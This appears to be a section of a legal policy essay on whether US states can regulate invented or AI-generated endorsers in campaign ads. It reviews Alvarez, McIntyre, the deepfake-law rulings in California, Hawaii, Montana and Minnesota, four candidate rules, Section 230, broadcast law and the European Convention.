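Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under federal law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down that law. Four justices held that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false, and two more agreed that this law went too far. The government can still punish a lie that does more than state a falsehood, such as one that defrauds someone of money. The justices also suggested that the government could publish a list of medal recipients, so that anyone could expose an impostor.

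The nurse ad is a similar lie, because the campaign knowingly claims a credential that nobody holds. Unlike Alvarez, who seems to have been showing off, Lee's campaign wants votes, but courts have not generally treated a vote as the kind of gain that turns a lie into fraud. Nor could the government expose the lie by publishing a list of nurses who support Lee. A state's register of licensed nurses might expose an invented nurse who gave her full name, but the scriptwriter could leave the name out.

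Two cases from 2014 concern lies in campaigns. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, a federal appeals court struck down the part of Minnesota's law on false campaign statements that covered ballot measures. The judges thought opponents could answer false claims themselves. They also objected that anyone could file a complaint, which let political enemies use complaints to attack each other. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* began when an anti-abortion group accused Ohio congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He complained under the state's ban on false campaign statements. The Supreme Court decided only that the group could challenge the ban before the state punished anyone. A federal district court struck down the ban three months later, and an appeals court agreed in 2016.

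Other cases concern whether speakers must name themselves. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had acted mostly alone. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that she had a right to stay anonymous. The ruling protected a signature that made one woman look like a group, but nobody had suggested that her leaflets were misleading. The operator of the avatar account can therefore cite *McIntyre* to defend hiding her own name, but the case gives weaker support for inventing a voter.

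*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) is famous for freeing corporations to spend money on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld the duty to name an ad's sponsor. They reasoned that a disclaimer stops nobody from speaking and helps voters judge what they hear. A state that defends a sponsor disclaimer must show a substantial relation to an important interest, a test called exacting scrutiny. A state that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, and must show that its rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass that test. Much of the legal argument over invented endorsers comes down to which of these tests a court would use. (The ban on fake cough syrup testimonials faces neither, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.)

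### What courts have decided about deepfake laws

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in July 2024 in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". That September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). They challenged two of the laws. AB 2839 let anyone who received deceptive media about a candidate sue the person who had posted it, and AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such media. Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, according to Spoto's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He struck down AB 2839 on 29 August.

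In his opinion on AB 2839, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He objected to how the law pursued it:

- The law punished fakes that might harm a candidate but allowed fakes that flattered one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
- Defamation law and fraud law require an actual injury, and fraud also requires that somebody relied on the lie. AB 2839 required neither.
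- Almost anyone could sue, including over a repost.
- California had less restrictive options, such as fact-checking, public education, and existing law on defamation, privacy and copyright.

Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. One would cover only plainly false statements about matters such as when and where to vote. Another would let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them. Neither would do much about the nurse ad, which doesn't mention voting procedures or defame anyone.

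California argued that satirists could comply by adding a label. Mendez answered that a compulsory label would "kill the joke". He had accepted spoken disclaimers on audio deepfakes in an earlier order, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*. In the final ruling, however, he found that no part of AB 2839 could stand alone. California appealed in September 2025, and Kohls's lawyers responded in March 2026. The appeals court is not known to have ruled. The suit did not challenge AB 2355, which requires committees to put an AI disclosure on their ads and would cover the nurse ad.

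Hawaii lost a similar case on 30 January 2026. The satirical website the Babylon Bee had challenged Act 191, which covered election ads that realistically showed an individual saying or doing something they had not. Distributors were liable if they recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Shanlyn Park's reasoning. The law allowed deceptive media with a label, but Park still applied strict scrutiny. The state argued that corrections come too late and cited its own expert's view that education would cost more than a ban. Park replied, quoting the Supreme Court, that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". She also found the law vague, since speakers had to guess what an official would consider a risk to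 a candidate. Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) called the ruling an important victory for satire.

Judge Susan Watters's September 2026 order in Montana is the most discouraging ruling for supporters of AI labels. Montana's law allowed AI media about a candidate or party in the last 60 days before an election if it carried a label, but Watters held that the law probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Dan Bartel had also objected to the law's exemptions for news media, arguing in his complaint, as Kiowa County Press reported: "Institutional media may traffic in deepfakes; independent political speakers may not." The order protects only Bartel and his committee, and it is not a final judgment.

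Minnesota has kept its ban so far, but it hasn't won the constitutional argument. Kohls challenged that law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted his Harris video without saying that it was a parody. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that the law didn't threaten Kohls, because a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the statute. The law did threaten Franson, since there was evidence that a sitting governor and a senator had thought the video realistic. But she had waited more than sixteen months to seek an injunction against a law she had voted for, and the court upheld the refusal to grant one solely because of that delay.

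In March, Kohls's lawyers asked the full court to rehear the case. In the petition, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the ban depends only on how realistic a video is and has no exception for a label in the title. The outcome is not known. If the panel's reading stands, a clear notice that the nurse is invented would probably also exempt her ad from Minnesota's ban, assuming the ban covers invented people at all.

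### Whether invented people make an easier case

The three losing states were defending laws about real people against challenges from satirists or a committee that mocked politicians. A law on fabricated endorsers might do better because an official can decide whether an endorser exists without making a political judgment. In *Driehaus*, an official would have had to decide whether a vote for a health care law was a vote for taxpayer-funded abortion, which is a question about policy. Having a clear factual test would help a state answer objections like Park's about vagueness. It wouldn't settle whether the state may punish the lie, because Alvarez won even though whether he had a medal was just as plain a fact.

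The sponsor also usually knows whether an endorser is real. Courts protect some false statements because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will keep quiet about things that are true. That concern doesn't apply to a campaign that invents an endorser, because it does so knowingly.

The state's best argument is probably that existing law provides no other remedy. Mendez and Park both counted defamation and privacy suits among the less restrictive options, and Hawaii conceded that much of what its law restricted was already defamation. But those suits need a real plaintiff, and the nurse ad has none, so there the state could show that its rule fills a gap. It would still have to explain why education and corrections by opponents aren't enough, and Mendez faulted California for offering no substantial evidence that they aren't. The experiments in which viewers missed about half of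 the synthetic speakers would help, but none measured whether corrections work.

However, without a real plaintiff there is also no identifiable victim. Defamation and fraud fall outside the First Amendment's protection largely because somebody suffers a loss that a court can examine. The nurse ad deceives voters, and none of them can show that it caused them a loss or changed the result. Mendez held that an intent to deceive voters and sway their votes is not enough by itself. This is a serious problem for any rule that punishes the nurse ad. It's much less serious if the nurse asks for money, because a donor who relied on her story and gave $25 lost a definite sum. A ban on invented endorsers in fundraising appeals would therefore be easier to defend than one covering all campaign ads.

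The remaining objection is that fiction and satire are ordinary speech. Varet's confessing avatars, Cuomo's criminals and the couple at the kitchen table are all invented people, and a law that covered them would be hard to defend. Most of these could be separated from the nurse ad by asking whether a reasonable viewer would take the words as one real person's own statement. Officials will still misjudge some cases, though, and slow procedures like Montana's make those mistakes more harmful.

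These points make disclosure rules easier to defend when the endorser is invented, but make punishment harder to justify. Voters have an interest in knowing whether an endorser exists, even if nobody can prove an injury. That interest is close to the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Citizens United*, but it is not enough to justify a fine for lying.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | Nurse ad | Criminals ad | Avatar account | Actor ad | Re-voiced ad | Likely result in a US court |
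|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on any AI-generated endorser | Yes | Yes, unless satire is exempt | Only if unpaid posts count | No | Yes | Uncertain, better if limited to committees' paid ads |
| Written consent for every testimonial | Yes | Yes, unless satire is exempt | Only if its operator counts as a sponsor | Yes | No, the supporter has consented | Uncertain, better if disclosure is an alternative |
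| Ban on inventing endorsers with intent to deceive | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if anyone finds the operator | Yes | Probably not | Probably struck down |
| No new rule | No | No | No | No | No | Nothing to challenge |

#### A label on AI-generated endorsers

A rule requiring campaigns to label invented endorsers lets the ad run and adds a true statement to it. An investigator can prove a breach from the production files, and no official has to judge what the endorser says, such as an invented nurse's opinion of hospital waiting times. Supporters can present the label as a small addition to the authorisation statement, which courts have long accepted.

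The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the label "AI-generated" doesn't tell voters whose interests an ad serves. The rule also doesn't cover ads in which an actor plays an invented endorser, so a judge could reasonably ask why voters need protection from one version of a lie and not the other. Supporters could answer that AI makes invented endorsers cheap enough to produce by the hundred. That is a fair reason for legislators to start with AI, but a court applying strict scrutiny might not accept it. Requiring the words "this person is not real" on any fabricated endorser, including one played by an actor, would remove the objection.

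Label size is another difficulty. Hawaii's law required a video's label to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Kohls's lawyers complained that California's label wouldn't fit on his videos. A smaller label would be easier to defend in court, but viewers in the label experiments often missed small type.

The best-known template is Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*. It bans deceptive deepfakes in the 90 days before an election unless they carry the line "This video has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", or the equivalent for images and audio. It exempts satire. A depicted candidate can ask a court to stop publication, and the election agency can fine violators, usually up to $1,000 but up to $10,000 for repeat offenders.

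The model law bans only deepfakes "of a candidate or party", so it applies to none of the five test cases. A state could extend the ban by adding fabricated endorsers to the definition. But Montana's law shares the model's wording about depicting "a candidate or political party with the intent to injure", and after Watters's order a state that copies the model can expect a lawsuit. The model is less one-sided than AB 2839 because it also covers media meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", which could include a flattering fake.

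#### Written consent for every testimonial

The consent rule applies whatever technology an ad uses. A sponsor that shows or quotes a supporter must hold a form signed by a real person, and an investigator who suspects the supporter is invented can ask to see it. The rule covers the nurse ad and the actor ad equally. It permits the re-voiced ad, in which a real person holds the opinion. To stop an actress from signing on the nurse's behalf, the signer would have to confirm on the form that she has the job and the opinion the ad describes.

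Those who favour requiring signatures can point to Florida and Minnesota, which already require permission before a campaign claims an individual's support. In 2017 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Minnesota's law in the case of Michelle MacDonald, the judicial candidate who had claimed a party committee's support. That case concerned a false claim about a real organisation, so it does not show that a state may require a signature for every quotation.

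Since nobody can sign for an invented person, a strict version of the rule would ban fictional testimonials, including Varet's ad. A state could avoid this by letting sponsors either keep a signed form or say in the ad that the speaker is invented. The rule would then work mostly as a disclosure law, which courts might review less strictly, though Park's ruling shows that an optional label doesn't guarantee this treatment.

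*McIntyre* is relevant here too. A nurse who supports Lee under a pseudonym would need assurance that her form stays in the campaign's files unless an investigator has a reason to ask for it. A neighbour who quotes a friend on a home-made leaflet should not need a form, so the duty would have to apply only to candidates, committees and perhaps large spenders. It would then not cover an avatar account run by an enthusiast.

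One 2026 New York bill, the State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law*, resembles a consent rule. It would ban realistic deceptive media during the campaign unless the people depicted had consented in writing. If that covers only real people, the bill does not restrict invented ones. If it also covers invented people, the bill would ban the nurse ad even with a label, because nobody could consent to it. Courts have ruled against Hawaii and Montana laws that allowed labelled media, so New York's ban would be harder to defend in that respect, though it exempts satire and treats flattering and hostile fakes alike.

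#### A ban on inventing endorsers with intent to deceive

Of the four rules, this one targets deception of voters most directly. It would apply to the nurse ad, the actor ad and the avatar account because each was meant to make voters believe in a person who doesn't exist. It would not apply to Varet or Cuomo, since neither tried to pass off the characters as real. A penalty might also deter a campaign that would regard the consequences of omitting a label as minor.

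But the state would be punishing a political lie because it is a lie, which courts refused to allow in *Alvarez* and *281 Care*. Requiring intent doesn't solve this, because Alvarez knew he was lying. Proving intent also means going through a campaign's scripts and emails, possibly weeks before the vote and on a rival's complaint. A legislature could limit the ban to candidates and committees, let only a neutral agency bring cases, and make a public correction the usual remedy. These changes would answer some of Mendez's objections, but probably not the basic one.

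New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* (2026) would go further than an intent ban. It would replace New York's label requirement with a ban that covers even distributors who don't know the media is deceptive. A candidate who distributed a consultant's deceptive footage, believing it was real, would break the law. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has required at least recklessness before a state can punish false statements about public officials, and a court would probably require it here too.

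Both New York bills would replace the label requirement with a ban but keep the current procedure for early relief. When a candidate asks for such relief before an election, the court must grant it if the candidate is "more likely than not" to win the case and a workable remedy exists. Judges normally also weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. The procedure would matter more under a ban because a campaign could no longer comply with the order by adding a label, and the ad would disappear shortly before the vote on a judge's first impression of the case.

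#### No new rule

Leaving correction to opponents and the press avoids all these problems, and judges have repeatedly preferred it. Lee's rival can ask the campaign to produce its nurse. If the campaign can't, the story would probably hurt Lee more than a $2,500 fine. Reporters got results from TikTok and from Bruce Blakeman's campaign before any official did. In the California case, an expert for the plaintiffs pointed to Community Notes, X's system for users to add corrections to posts, as a remedy that already works on a large scale.

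The weak point, as with complaints to election officials, is that somebody first has to suspect that the nurse is invented. Rivals might respond by challenging every endorser, and real nurses, including those who prefer not to give their names, would have to prove that they exist.

A state can help without restricting anyone's speech. Mendez mentioned public education and committees on deceptive election content, and the Babylon Bee's side suggested a government database that flags deceptive media. Officials could also offer a voluntary check, in which they privately confirm that an endorser exists and the campaign can say so in the ad. This would give honest campaigns an advantage, since the nurse ad's sponsor couldn't get that confirmation. The check would also make mandatory rules harder to defend, because a challenger could cite it as the less restrictive alternative.

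### Platforms, broadcasters and Congress

Each of the three new rules would have to bind the sponsor, not the company that carries the ad. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides inconsistent state law. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's account of the appeal, Mendez ruled against AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230.

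X, Elon Musk's social network, has made the same argument against Minnesota's ban. In July 2025 a judge put X's constitutional claims on hold but let its Section 230 claim proceed (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December she denied X's request for a ruling in its favour because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). According to FindLaw, users who spread deepfakes may face charges under the Minnesota law, but the platform may not.

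Section 230 would not protect Lee's campaign, which created the nurse. It is less clear whether the law would protect a platform whose own AI tool generated her at the campaign's request, because it covers only content that somebody else provides.

The federal Communications Act forbids broadcast stations to censor a candidate's ad that includes the candidate's own voice or picture. If Lee is running for Congress, the on-air approval message puts Lee's voice or picture in the nurse ad, so a station that discovered the nurse was invented would still have to run the ad unaltered, and any label would have to come from Lee's campaign. The station could refuse the same ad from an outside group. Public Citizen's model law therefore exempts stations "where federal law requires broadcasters to air advertisements from legally qualified candidates".

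The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one. A federal law aimed at AI rules would threaten the labeling rule for AI-generated endorsers but probably not the consent rule, which doesn't mention AI.

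### How the European Convention differs

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom and most other European countries, also protects political speech. But Article 10 allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights mostly asks whether a restriction is proportionate, and it leaves governments some room to choose. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld the British ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. That ban goes much further than any of the four rules would, because it keeps every paid political endorsement, real or invented, off the air.

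The European Court of Human Rights limits how governments can punish campaign lies. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer had handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper that falsely reported the death of the president, who was running for re-election. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. The European Court ruled that this violated his rights, partly because he had not produced the forgery himself and the penalty was so severe.

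A labeling or consent rule with modest fines would probably survive under this approach. Even a ban on inventing endorsers might survive if it applied to the people who make the ad and exempted satire. A supporter prosecuted for sharing a clip of the nurse without knowing she was invented would have a much stronger free speech claim.
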